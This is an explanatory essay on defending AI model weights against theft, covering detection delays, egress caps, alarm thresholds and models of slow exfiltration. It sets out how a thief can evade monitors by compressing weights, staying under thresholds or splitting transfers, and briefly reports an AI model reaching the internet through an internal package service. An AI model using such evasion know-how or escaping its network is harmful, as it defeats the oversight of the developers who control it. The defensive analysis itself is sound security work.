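The queue was long because Capita often had one analyst per shift, while the ICO considers three typical for a company of its size. Capita aimed to answer 95% of its high-priority alerts within an hour, but had answered fewer than 30% in time every month since November 2022. It told the regulator that the team was dealing with an unusually high number of alerts. The daily number of high-priority alerts had doubled that March, but in January, with fewer alerts, the team had met the target only 19% of the time. Capita also described the one-hour target as deliberately ambitious, which is hard to accept because the target is close to the average among the 16 firms the ICO looked up.

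Capita may also have been slow to isolate the laptop. It said its security team could not take the laptop off the network immediately and had to raise a ticket to have it removed. The ICO pointed out that, according to the manufacturer, the security software could quarantine a machine with a single click, so Capita may have had the tool but not configured it properly. Capita also said that the software had automatically stopped the malicious process, which it had not mentioned in earlier answers. Either way, the process ran long enough to install two more tools for the intruder.

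Capita had another chance to limit the theft on 29 March. It had declared a major incident eight hours before the first byte left, so it already knew about the intrusion, but it still lost the data. The first transfer was 827 megabytes, which would not have triggered a detector with a threshold of 20 gigabytes. Between 17:26 and midnight the intruder took less than two gigabytes. Most of the data left from the following day, mainly through Rclone, a legitimate program for copying files to cloud storage. If Capita had blocked outbound transfers that first evening, including those made through Rclone, it would have prevented the loss of more than 99% of the data.

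Blocking all unusual outbound traffic would be drastic in normal operations, but it is much easier to justify during a known intrusion, when a large transfer to an unfamiliar address is far more likely to be theft.

### The price of automatic cut-off

If Capita's software had isolated the laptop automatically at 08:00, the intruder would have had eight minutes instead of 58 hours. Companies hesitate to let a detector cut off traffic automatically because large transfers are common and few of them are thefts.

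Imagine a company that makes 10,000 legitimate large transfers a day and has a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one legitimate transfer in a thousand. An automatic system would cut ten of them every day. If a real theft occurs once in 1,000 days, the number of false alarms before it is

10,000 transfers a day × 0.001 × 1,000 days = 10,000.

Even if the detector never misses a theft, only about one alert in 10,000 is real. Companies usually have a person check each alert. Ten alerts a day at 15 minutes each take two and a half hours, which is manageable. But an analyst who has cleared thousands of harmless alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and may clear the real one just as quickly. The British Library's staff investigated a suspicious login for several hours and still reopened the account.

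Whether automatic cut-off is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. The $78 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4 is a rough stand-in for the harm of losing a model. At that figure, a cut-off that always worked would pay for itself as long as the average wrongly cut transfer cost less than $7,800. Interrupting a backup that restarts by itself costs almost nothing, while interrupting a transfer to an important customer could cost far more. If the company expects a theft only once in 10,000 days, about 27 years, the break-even cost falls to $780.

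This calculation leaves out how staff react. A team whose nightly transfer keeps failing will ask for an exemption, and every exemption gives a thief a route that the detector does not monitor. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the detector would wrongly cut one transfer a day, or 1,000 before each theft. But reducing the rate that far usually requires a higher threshold or a longer look at each transfer, so more data leaves before the connection is cut.

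A company also has to decide what happens when the monitoring breaks. OpenAI designed its system to stop model output if the system goes down. The same rule for egress would prevent a thief from opening a route by disabling the monitoring, but every monitoring fault would also stop legitimate transfers.

### Fewer destinations, slower transfers and advance approval

A company can avoid most false alarms by making fewer transfers that could trigger them. A server that stores weights rarely needs to send anything to the internet. If it makes ten legitimate large transfers a day instead of 10,000, the same detector raises a false alarm once every 100 days, and about ten false alarms precede each theft.

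OpenAI goes further and trains its most advanced models without internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically. When no outside connection is legitimate, a single packet to an outside address is suspicious, so the detector doesn't have to wait for a ten-minute total. False alarms should be rare, and a wrongly stopped training job can usually resume from its last saved copy.

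Few networks can do without outside connections. Servers need software updates, and a developer has to copy its weights to the data centres where customers use the model. A thief may be able to use one of these permitted routes. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's models got out to the internet through an internal service for fetching software packages. OpenAI has since designed its controls so that compromising one supporting service should not open a way to the internet. If a company permits connections to cloud storage, the thief may have an account with the same provider, so the company has to restrict which accounts can receive the data as well as which addresses.

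Where a company can't shorten the list of destinations much, it can make false alarms less disruptive by slowing a suspicious transfer before stopping it. An employee whose transfer is slowed by mistake has to wait but doesn't have to start again. If the detector in the invented theft had limited the connection to 10 gigabytes an hour at 01:16, only 15 more gigabytes would have left during the 90 minutes of review and decision, for a total of 68 gigabytes instead of 355. The limit has to apply to all of the suspect machine's outgoing traffic, or the thief can get around it by opening more connections.

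Slowing a transfer works only if someone reviews the alert fairly soon. If nobody looked until 09:00 on Monday, over 550 more gigabytes would leave even at the reduced speed. A rule like OpenAI's solves this by stopping the transfer unless someone clears it. If the system slowed the transfer at 01:16 and cut it at 01:46, the thief would get 58 gigabytes no matter how long the alert went unread.

The same rule would have isolated Capita's laptop at 08:30, almost four hours before the intruder obtained the administrator account. But Capita was leaving more than 70% of its high-priority alerts unanswered for over an hour, so the rule would also have taken many other devices offline, probably often for no good reason. Isolating devices by default doesn't replace hiring enough analysts, but it does make a shortage of them obvious to managers long before a theft.

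With advance approval, people decide whether to allow a large transfer before it starts, so they don't have to hurry while data is leaving. Staff register the transfer's source, destination, size and time, and the system cuts any large transfer that isn't registered. Most large transfers are likely to be scheduled jobs that repeat, which standing approvals can cover. If a company has 10,000 large transfers a day and 9,900 are routine, that leaves 100 new requests a day. The system then cuts legitimate transfers mainly when somebody forgets to register one, or when an urgent repair can't wait for approval.

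An intruder with an engineer's password could also request approval, so a second person should have to confirm anything that involves the weights. Approvals also need to be narrow, because a thief who needs to send two terabytes might be able to use a general permission for "backups" but would get little use from permission to send 500 gigabytes of them to a fixed address. The thief's best option may then be to keep each transfer below the size that requires approval, which would make the theft take much longer.

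## How fast detection must be to stop a multi-terabyte theft

A slower theft gives the defender more time, and how much more depends on the size of the files. For a model's weights, the size is easy to calculate:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

A model's parameters are its individual weights, and developers commonly store each one in two bytes, one byte or half a byte. Using fewer bytes makes the weights less exact, but it shrinks the file and makes the model cheaper to run. A model with two trillion parameters takes up 4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, 2 terabytes at one byte and 1 terabyte at half a byte.

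Companies that keep their weights private rarely publish parameter counts, but Elon Musk has put Grok-3 and Grok-4, made by his company xAI, at three trillion parameters each and Grok-5 at six trillion. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that the two older models would each fill 1.5 terabytes at half a byte per parameter or 3 terabytes at one byte. Grok-5 would fill 3 to 6 terabytes on the same assumptions. Open-weight models are a good check on this calculation because anyone can download their files and measure them. RAND suggests using them to estimate how file size relates to parameter count in closed models.

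A 4-terabyte file is therefore a realistic example for a leading model, and it is twice the size of the file in the hypothetical theft.

### The deadline at different speeds

For a file of known size, the condition for stopping a theft in progress becomes

detection latency + response delay < file size × fraction needed ÷ outgoing rate.

The right-hand side is the detection deadline. The fraction needed is the share of the file a thief must have before it is useful. Network speeds are usually given in bits per second and file sizes in bytes. A byte has eight bits, so a 4-terabyte file is 32 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the whole file takes 32,000 seconds to transfer, or 8.9 hours.

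A thief may also compress the file before sending it. A January 2026 study reports that attackers could shrink model weights 16- to 100-fold. The last two columns of the table use those figures and assume that the thief needs the whole compressed file.

| Outgoing rate | Whole file needed | Half the file needed | File shrunk 16-fold | File shrunk 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 5.3 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 20 seconds | 3 seconds |
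| 10 gigabits per second | 53 minutes | 27 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 8.9 hours | 4.4 hours | 33 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 3.7 days | 1.9 days | 5.6 hours | 53 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 37 days | 19 days | 2.3 days | 8.9 hours |

At 100 gigabits per second, the theft is over before AWS's log service would normally deliver the first record of it, which takes about six minutes even with one-minute windows. At 10 gigabits per second, an automatic cut-off 17 minutes after the first byte would keep more than two thirds of the file from being stolen. If people have to review the alert and decide what to do, and the connection stays open for 107 minutes as in the earlier timeline, the theft finishes almost an hour before the connection is cut.

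At 1 gigabit per second, an attacker would take a fifth of the file in the same 107 minutes. But the hypothetical company, whose alert waited from Saturday to Monday, took 57.5 hours to recognise the theft and cut the connection. In that time, it would have lost the whole file at 1 gigabit per second, or about two-thirds of it at 100 megabits per second.

Compressing the file 100-fold shortens the transfer as much as a connection 100 times faster. If the file is uncompressed, a process that takes 107 minutes is quick enough as long as the thief can send no more than about 5 gigabits per second. The limit falls to about 310 megabits per second if the file is compressed 16-fold, and to 50 megabits per second at 100-fold. The defender can't know in advance whether a thief will compress the file, so it makes sense to plan for a compressed one. But compressing several terabytes takes computing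 power, and a thief who uses the victim's machines for it gives the victim another chance to notice the intrusion before any of the file leaves.

The outgoing rate in the formula is the speed at which the thief sends data. It may be well below the speed of the line if other traffic uses part of the capacity or the receiving computer is slow, but a defender still has to plan for the highest rate the equipment allows. If several data centres hold copies of the weights, a thief who has broken into more than one can take a different part of the file from each, and the rates add up. Taking a fifth of the file from each of five sites, at 100 megabits per second per site, reduces the time from 3.7 days to 18 hours.

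A thief who loses the connection after sending 60% of the file needs only the other 40% next time, so defenders have less time to detect the second attempt. Developers may be able to stop the thief from combining the two parts by shuffling the weights between copies. A model gives the same answers when its neurons are reordered, as long as the weights connected to them move too, but pieces copied before and after a shuffle don't fit together unless the thief can work out how the order changed.

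### How slow a theft must be for typical detection times

The same formula gives the transfer rate needed to copy a 4-terabyte file out within a given time. Sophos measured a gap of 1.87 hours between data theft and detection. Mandiant's median dwell times for 2025 were 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage.

| Time available | Rate for the whole file | Rate if shrunk 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
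| 1.87 hours | 4.8 gigabits per second | 300 megabits per second |
| 14 days | 26 megabits per second | 1.7 megabits per second |
| 122 days | 3 megabits per second | 0.2 megabits per second |

If a company takes 14 days to notice a transfer, a thief can copy the whole multi-terabyte file over a connection no faster than many homes have. If the company takes 122 days, the thief needs only about as much bandwidth as one high-definition video call.

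The 1.87-hour figure looks much better, but a developer shouldn't rely on it, because a thief who wants model weights has no reason to reveal the theft by encrypting files.

Dwell time is a rough substitute for detection latency. It can overstate the time an intruder has to send data, because it includes the days spent looking for the weights. In the hypothetical theft, only 56 hours of the 14 days came after the first byte left, so sending 4 terabytes would have required about 160 megabits per second, six times the rate in the table. The median can also understate the time available, because half of all intrusions last longer. If thieves reached the weights on the first day and sent them at a steady 26 megabits per second, a company that notices intruders as quickly as Mandiant's clients do would lose the complete file about half the time.

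An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 shows that a quick response helps little when detection is slow. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's own document, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models. They could access the Mythos Preview model for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

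The contractors could use the models but never had access to the weights, and Anthropic presumably monitors the weights more closely than a supplier's platform. Still, sending 4 terabytes over two weeks requires no more than 27 megabits per second, and cutting the response time from 90 minutes to zero would barely change that rate.

Typical detection times are therefore far too slow to protect weights on any fast connection. A developer needs either monitoring that detects this particular kind of theft within minutes or hours, or a connection slow enough that later detection still comes before the copying finishes.

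### What an egress cap adds

An egress cap lets the defender plan for the capped rate instead of the line's full speed, and halving the cap doubles the time available to detect and stop the theft.

The cap must cover every place that holds the weights, and it also slows the developer's own transfers. At 100 megabits per second, copying a 4-terabyte model to another data centre takes 3.7 days. Because the weights fit on a few storage drives, a developer could instead physically carry them from the training site to the data centre that serves customers, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*.

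A cap on outgoing data must be high enough to let through the answers that customers receive. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that one large AI provider produced about 100 trillion tokens of output a month in mid-2025. At two bytes per token, that is 200 terabytes a month, or 0.7 terabytes a day from each of ten data centres. With an allowance for growth, the post's estimate is 1 to 10 terabytes per data centre per day. The estimate is rough because the number of data centres and the share of tokens that are output are both guesses.

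Transferring 1 to 10 terabytes a day takes an average speed of 93 to 930 megabits per second. The cap would have to be somewhat higher to handle busy hours. Even with a cap at the average, a thief who could use all the capacity would have the 4-terabyte file in four days at 1 terabyte a day, or about ten hours at 10 terabytes a day.

### Making room for a tighter cap

A company can lower the cap without turning customers away if it compresses the model's answers. In Greenblatt's design, the strong model runs in an inner data centre behind the cap, and an outer data centre serves customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model that the company wouldn't much mind losing.

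A customer's question goes from the outer data centre to the inner one, where the strong model writes the answer. Copies of the weak model in both data centres make the same predictions for each token in turn, so the inner data centre sends only enough information to identify the token that the strong model produced. The outer data centre combines this information with its own predictions to reconstruct the answer. It already has the question, so the inner data centre doesn't need to send that back.

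This technique is called arithmetic coding. If the weak model gave a token the probability *p*, sending it takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits. A highly predictable token takes almost no bits, one with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

Greenblatt thinks 100-fold compression is plausible, which would reduce the text to an average of about 0.1 bits per token. That is optimistic, since the weak model would typically have to give the token the strong model chose a probability of about 93%. To help reach that level, Greenblatt would train the strong model to write shorter and more predictable answers, though this might lower their quality.

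Measured results are more modest. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* reports that a small open model compressed chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, or 9% with small sets of extra weights, each adapted to one kind of conversation. In the post's example, a data centre holds a 1-terabyte model and normally sends out 1 terabyte a day, so a thief using the whole connection needs one day to steal the model. Ordinary arithmetic coding allows a cap on outgoing data about five times lower, which extends the deadline for detecting the theft to five days. The adapted versions extend it to ten days.

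A thief who shrinks the weights can cancel this gain. If a data centre holds a 4-terabyte model and sends out 4 terabytes a day, compressing its answers tenfold lengthens the deadline for detecting the theft from one day to ten. If the thief shrinks the weights 16-fold, the deadline falls to 15 hours, and at 100-fold it falls to 2.4 hours. Without compressing the answers, those deadlines would be 90 minutes and 14 minutes.

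These deadlines assume that the thief can use the whole connection, which is very pessimistic. If weights take up all the permitted traffic, customers get no answers and start to complain. Greenblatt considers whether a thief could avoid this by creating a huge amount of fake customer traffic or by hiding data in real answers. Fake traffic on that scale would be hard to keep up unnoticed, and hidden data would probably make the answers worse or strange. If the thief can safely use only 5% of the traffic, the four-day deadline becomes 80 days and the ten-hour deadline becomes about eight days. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody has published a measurement of the share that a skilled thief could use.

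### Limiting the total instead of the speed

A cap on speed alone still lets a patient thief take everything eventually. Greenblatt's more ambitious idea is to limit the total data that leaves during the model's lifetime. If that total is smaller than the part of the file a thief needs, the theft can't succeed over the network, even if the thief controls every server behind the limit.

The idea depends on how much text a model writes compared with its number of parameters. Greenblatt starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, which suggests training a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A company that expected its best model to write far more text than it had read in training would probably do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expects the model's total output to be at most 10 to 100 times its training text, and perhaps much less.

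That range is too wide to show whether a total limit would stop the theft. A two-trillion-parameter model would read 40 trillion tokens in training. If it later wrote the same number, its output would be 80 terabytes before compression, or 20 times the size of the 4-terabyte file. Compressing that output 100-fold would leave 0.8 terabytes, and the total limit would stop a thief who needed most of the file. If the model wrote 100 times as many tokens, even the compressed output would be 20 times the size of the file. A thief who could shrink the weights 16-fold would need only 0.25 terabytes, so the limit would fail even at the lower output if the thief could use a third of the traffic.

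Greenblatt wrote before OpenAI released GPT-5, and use has grown enormously since. The 200 terabytes a month estimated for one provider in mid-2025 are 50 times the size of the example file. Some of that output surely came from smaller models, which matter less to protect, but a limit on total outgoing data now looks hard to achieve for a leading model with a mass market. It is much more promising for a model used only by the company's own researchers, who could work in a neighbouring building behind a second limit. Most of what the model writes would then never need to leave. Reasoning that a model writes before answering, and that the customer doesn't see, wouldn't need to leave either.

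Either kind of limit depends on the equipment that enforces it. A thief with an administrator's password may be able to change a firewall setting that limits the rate. Greenblatt proposes outgoing cables that are physically too slow to carry the whole model quickly, with several independent devices to count what passes through. A thief can't speed up such a cable through software. Someone could still carry a drive out of the building, so Greenblatt also proposes a single entrance and searches of everyone who leaves.

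Greenblatt, who admits to not being a security expert, guesses that the proposal has about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defence. A thief who can't take the weights out because of the limit could still use the stolen access to run the model on the company's own machines. Greenblatt thinks this is probably much less harmful than a complete theft, partly because the company might discover and stop it.

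### Anthropic's caps

Anthropic is the clearest public example of a developer that uses egress caps to protect weights. It introduced the caps in May 2025 and called them preliminary. It said it would block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use pointed to a theft, and that it expected eventually to set the limits so low that it would be very difficult to finish a theft before being detected. A longer document published with the announcement described the caps as experimental and as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside.

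Setting up the caps also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it says improved detection and response. This is plausible, because a detector can't flag unusual transfers if nobody knows what normal ones look like.

By February 2026, the caps were first on a list of ten notable protections for weights. Anthropic wrote that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still includes them among the ten, but notes that the public version blacks out caveats on six of the protections without revealing which six, so the caps may have exceptions that outsiders don't know about.

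Anthropic has not published the transfer rate its caps allow, which is understandable because a thief could use the number to plan a transfer that stays below it. But outsiders can't calculate whether the caps are low enough without knowing that rate, the size of the weights and how long Anthropic needs to react. For a 4-terabyte theft, a cap of 4 gigabits per second would be low enough if the company needed 107 minutes to stop it, but the cap would have to be below 27 megabits per second if it needed two weeks.

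Anthropic doesn't claim that these protections are sufficient against states that specifically target it or insiders with access to the systems that process weights. A bandwidth cap might still slow these attackers down, since the time a file takes to transfer at a given speed doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. But a state is more likely than an ordinary criminal to find a way to raise the cap or go around it.

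In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, including air-gapped operation. It spent most of the effort measuring how much the isolation would slow its staff, and didn't build the matching physical security. It now plans to run models for use in isolated environments soon, although early discussions in May had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two.

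RAND points out that commercial models have to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. It also notes that most people who work with the weights don't need to read the whole file freely. A developer can give them an interface that lets them use the model but resists copying. An intruder who takes over such an account can get answers from the model but has to find another way to the weights.

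### The theft in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of an invented American company called OpenBrain, in February 2027. The thieves use an insider's credentials to take a 3-terabyte file in pieces from about 25 servers. Each server sends about 4% of the file at just under 1 gigabyte per second, so each piece leaves in a couple of minutes. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

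Each server's 4 per cent share of the 3-terabyte file is 120 gigabytes (the scenario rounds this to 100), which takes two minutes to send at 1 gigabyte per second. The servers could send the whole file in two minutes if they all sent at once, or in 50 minutes if they took turns, and either fits easily into two hours.

The claim that the thieves avoid a major spike in traffic is less convincing. Twenty-five servers sending at once would use 25 gigabytes per second, a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity in the story, while sending one at a time would use only 1%. But even 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second is roughly 9 to 90 times the estimated average flow of answers to customers from a real data centre. The theft would blend in only if OpenBrain was also sending out large amounts of other data, such as backups or copies of its own models.

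In the story, an AI system that monitors traffic notices an anomalous transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House, but the thieves keep the weights. The automatic cut-off described earlier, which took 17 minutes, would have been too slow for a two-minute deadline, but with a 50-minute deadline it would have stopped the theft after a third of the file. A total cap of 1 gigabit per second would have stretched the transfer to 6.7 hours, enough time for people to read the alert and act. OpenBrain later takes a similar step by closing many of its fast outgoing connections. Its next model is also larger, at about 10 terabytes, so it would take even longer to steal over a slow connection.

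In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) considers a developer protected against a class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by such attackers to steal its model weights in under two months. Dean puts the rate of such a theft at about 2 terabytes a month, an average of only 6 megabits per second. At that rate, stealing 4 terabytes would take the full two months.

A data centre that serves customers can't set its cap at 6 megabits, because its answers alone need roughly 15 to 150 times as much. To meet Dean's standard, the developer would have to compress the answers, limit the thief to a small part of the traffic, or detect the theft before it finishes. A cap doesn't help protect trade secrets, because Dean counts the loss of even one kilobyte of important research ideas in a month as a serious leak. Dean describes this as about a million times less data than a theft of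 weights, but 2 terabytes is actually two billion times as much as one kilobyte.

Two months is also short for a state operation. In the RAND categories that Dean uses, ordinary operations by state-sponsored groups last about a year, and top-priority ones last several years. A stolen model loses some of its value as newer ones appear, so a thief may not want to wait that long. A thief who spends a year on the transfer needs only 1 megabit per second to take 4 terabytes.

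## Slow theft and the growing chance of being noticed

A thief who spends a year on a multi-terabyte transfer can stay below almost any limit on outgoing traffic, but has to go unnoticed for the whole year. If the defender has the same chance p of finding the intruder on each day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^T.

If an intruder has a 1% chance of being detected each day, a ten-day theft succeeds 90% of the time, a 100-day theft 37%, and a year-long theft less than 3%.

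Published dwell times give rough values for p. Mandiant reports an overall median of 14 days for 2025. If victims find half of all intruders within that time, then (1 − p)^14 = 0.5 and p is about 4.8% a day. The espionage median of 122 days gives about 0.57% a day. Both values are probably too high for intruders in general, because the medians leave out intruders whom nobody has found. But they could be too low for an intruder who sends data every day, because many of the intruders in Mandiant's cases sent little or nothing for long periods.

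### How long a 3.6-terabyte theft would take

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which take up 3.6 terabytes at two bytes each. The paper assumes that the intruder already has access to the weights and has to send them out through a service that customers use. For a service that returns only text, the paper's upper estimate of what an intruder could send unnoticed is 600 megabytes a day, an average of 56 kilobits per second, which was the speed of a dial-up modem in the late 1990s.

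At that rate the full file takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. If the thief can shrink it 32-fold, the theft takes about 188 days. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1% a day, which gives the full theft a 0.2% chance of success and the shortened one an 83% chance. They count a theft as a failure if the defender detects it before the last piece leaves, because they expect part of a model to be worth far less than all of it.

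The next table adds the two values of p from Mandiant's medians.

| Daily chance of detection | Median time to detection | Success over 30 days | Success over 188 days | Success over 6,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 14 days | 23% | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 0.57% | 122 days | 84% | 34% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 693 days | 97% | 83% | 0.2% |

The 83% figure therefore assumes an intruder much harder to find than the typical spy. A 0.1% daily chance of detection implies a median dwell time of 693 days, nearly six times the espionage median. Brown and colleagues call the 0.1% value highly situational and justify it by assuming that attackers would adjust their activity to keep the risk low. Some intruders come fairly close to this level. The BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted 393 days on average, which implies a daily chance of detection of about 0.25% and a 62% chance of completing a 188-day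 theft.

The theft may also take longer than 188 days. Brown and colleagues describe 32-fold compression as extreme, and a model shrunk that far loses some of its ability. In their experiments, a small model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9% at the level they call 16-fold, and to 48.4% when they shrank it about twice as far. Random guessing would score about 25%. A thief who wanted the better 16-fold copy would need 375 days, and the chance of success would be 69% at p = 0.1% or 12% at p = 0.57%.

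The time spent reaching the weights also adds to the risk. If a spy has a 0.57% chance of being noticed each day and needs 30 days to find the weights, the chance of completing the whole operation falls from 34% to 29%.

### Intruders who are harder to find

A single value of p for all intruders doesn't fit Mandiant's figures. In its 2025 cases without ransomware, victims learned of 40.5% of intrusions within a week and 59.2% within 30 days. If every intruder had faced the same constant daily chance of being noticed, the 30-day share would have been 89%. BRICKSTORM intrusions went unnoticed for 393 days on average, but at 4.8% a day, an intruder would have about one chance in 280 million of lasting that long.

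The most likely explanation is that victims find the careless intruders early and the careful ones remain. Suppose half of intruders are careless and face a 4.8% chance of being detected each day, while the careful half face a 0.1% chance. The average is about 2.5% on the first day. After 60 days, victims have found almost all of the careless half, and the average among the remaining intruders has dropped to 0.3%, although no individual intruder has become harder to find.

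With a constant 2.5% chance of detection a day, fewer than 1% of 188-day thefts would succeed. In the mixed group, 83% of the careful intruders would succeed and almost none of the careless ones, for an overall rate of 41%. A developer who puts an average chance of detection into the formula can therefore greatly underestimate the risk of a slow theft, especially since a state that wants model weights is likely to assign some of its more careful people.

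### How the risk depends on speed

Brown and colleagues list another weakness of the constant-p model among their limitations: more activity by the attacker might increase the rate of detection. A thief who sends 400 gigabytes a day is presumably easier to notice than one who sends ten. A simple way to include this is to let the detection rate per day be

h₀ + k·R^a.

Here R is the amount of data the thief sends per day, and h₀ is the rate at which the defender would find an intruder who sent nothing, for example through a routine search of the logs. The sensitivity of the defender's alarm to R is set by k, and a sets how sharply the alarm's response grows as R increases. Doubling R doubles the daily risk from the alarm if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2.

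A file of size S takes S/R days to send, so the total risk that builds up during the theft is

(S/R) × (h₀ + k·R^a) = S × (h₀/R + k·R^(a−1)),

and the theft succeeds with probability e^(−total risk). The term with h₀ always shrinks as the thief speeds up, because a faster theft leaves fewer days for a routine search. The term with k depends on a. Below 1, it also shrinks as R rises, so the thief should send as fast as the connection allows. At exactly 1 it is constant: each gigabyte carries the same risk at any speed. The thief still does best by sending quickly, since this reduces the number of days.

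Above 1, the alarm term grows with speed, and going too fast becomes as dangerous as going too slowly. The total risk is lowest when

R^a = h₀ / (k × (a − 1)).

For a = 2, this is the speed at which the alarm and the routine searches contribute equally to the risk.

The table below shows the thief's chance of success with a 4-terabyte file. It assumes that h₀ is 0.57% a day and that sending 100 gigabytes a day adds another 1% a day, whatever the value of a. These values are illustrative, because nobody has published measurements of k or a for a real network.

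| Gigabytes sent per day | Duration | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 days | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| 40 | 100 days | 30% | 38% | 48% |
| 80 | 50 days | 48% | 50% | 55% |
| 400 | 10 days | 77% | 63% | 19% |
| 4,000 | 1 day | 93% | 67% | Almost zero |

When the chance of detection responds most weakly to the volume stolen, a thief who takes everything in one day succeeds 93% of the time. With a stronger response (a = 2), that thief almost always fails, and the best available plan takes about 53 days and succeeds 55% of the time.

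### What a sharper alarm gains

An alarm that responds sharply to the volume of data being transferred forces a thief to work slowly and stay in the network for weeks. This gives the defender time to detect the theft in other ways. An analyst may search the logs, for example, or an engineer may notice an unfamiliar process on a server. The alarm is useful even if it never goes off, because the thief slows down to avoid triggering it.

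A sharp alarm doesn't help much if its threshold is too high. Suppose an alarm ignores everything below 100 gigabytes a day and catches everything above. With the same h₀, a thief who sends slightly less than that for 40 days succeeds about 80% of the time, more often than against the more gradual alarm with a = 2. If the defender lowers the threshold to 10 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 400 days and the thief's chance of success falls to 10%.

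The defender can also improve the routine searches. In the example with a = 2, a tenfold increase in h₀ cuts the thief's best chance from 55% to 15%, the same reduction as making the alarm ten times as sensitive. The outcome depends more on h₀ when the alarm is sharper, because only the routine searches can catch a thief who stays safely below the threshold.

The formula assumes that detection stops the theft at once. If the whole file can leave before anyone recognises the theft and cuts the connection, a thief can ignore even a very sensitive alarm. An egress cap prevents such a fast transfer, so the alarm and the cap work best together.

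### Finding the theft among normal traffic

If a defender sets the alert threshold too low, ordinary traffic will keep setting off the alarm. *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (Caulfield, 2025) models this tradeoff as a game in which a thief chooses how long the theft takes and a defender chooses the thresholds. The model assumes that normal traffic on each connection follows a bell curve. An alert goes off when normal and stolen traffic together exceed the threshold, and any alert during a theft ends it.

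The model gives some support for values of a around 2. If the threshold is 2.4 standard deviations above average traffic, normal traffic alone exceeds it in 0.8% of periods. A theft that adds half a standard deviation raises this to 2.9%, one standard deviation to 8.1%, and two to 34%. Each doubling of the stolen volume therefore multiplies the increase above 0.8% by about 3.5 to 4.6, compared with four if a = 2.

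False alarms in the model also have the same effect as h₀. An unusually busy day can trigger an inspection that finds a thief who was sending almost nothing, so even the most patient thief can't wait forever.

As Caulfield increased the amount of data to steal, the thief's best duration rose from 40–50 periods to 280–350, while the rate stayed roughly constant. The expected haul hardly changed. In the basic version of the game, the thief could expect to get away with only about 1.1 of 20 units of data. Caulfield lets the thief profit from every unit, so a thief who needed a complete file would do worse.

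Steadier traffic forces the thief to steal more slowly, while more variable traffic favors faster theft and lets the thief take more data. The defender does best with lower thresholds on steadier connections, where they catch more theft and cause fewer false alarms. In the model, very low thresholds everywhere prevented almost all theft, but the constant inspections were very expensive.

It isn't obvious which kind of traffic a developer has. Brown and colleagues point out that servers running a language model do one narrow job, so their behaviour should be easy to predict. But they note that the load varies a lot, which could hide a thief.

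Durkota, Lisý and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 weeks of uploads by 5,864 Google Drive users (*Optimal strategies for detecting data exfiltration by Internal and External Attackers*). They sorted the users into seven groups and calculated the best alarm thresholds for each, allowing false alarms in 1% of six-hour windows. A thief could take two to three times as much when all users were treated as one group. Users whose uploads hardly varied were the safest, because almost any extra upload would exceed a threshold set at their normal level.

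The defenders in this model did better when they chose thresholds at random from a range. A thief who knows a fixed threshold can send data right up to it, while one who knows only the range has to send less. Thieves could take 24% to 42% more under fixed thresholds than under random ones.

A thief who could replace the user's normal uploads took about six times as much data as one who had to add to them, because the first could use the whole allowance. Durkota and colleagues therefore suggest that defenders schedule fake transfers and check that they arrive. If one goes missing, a thief may be sending stolen data in its place.

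The advice about thresholds probably applies to model weights too, but the amounts stolen in this study do not. The study assumes that data is worth 10% less to the thief for each window its theft is delayed, because the machine might go offline, the defender might find the intruder or the data might become useless. At that rate, the data loses about a third of its value every day. Few thieves would plan a six-month operation under those conditions, but a spy who faces a 0.57% daily chance of detection might.

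### 6.5 terabytes in ten months

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) describes a group of spies that took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one victim over ten months, the group's largest known theft from a single organisation. The group had broken into at least 141 organisations since 2006, and Mandiant believes it is Unit 61398 of the Chinese army.

That is an average of about 21 gigabytes a day, or 2 megabits per second. The intruders didn't work in every victim's network every day, so the rate was probably higher while they were sending data. At the same average pace, a 4-terabyte model would take just over six months to steal. This pace is about 36 times the upper limit in Brown and colleagues' text-only calculation, so a thief who sustained it would need only 168 days to take their full 3.6-terabyte file without shrinking it.

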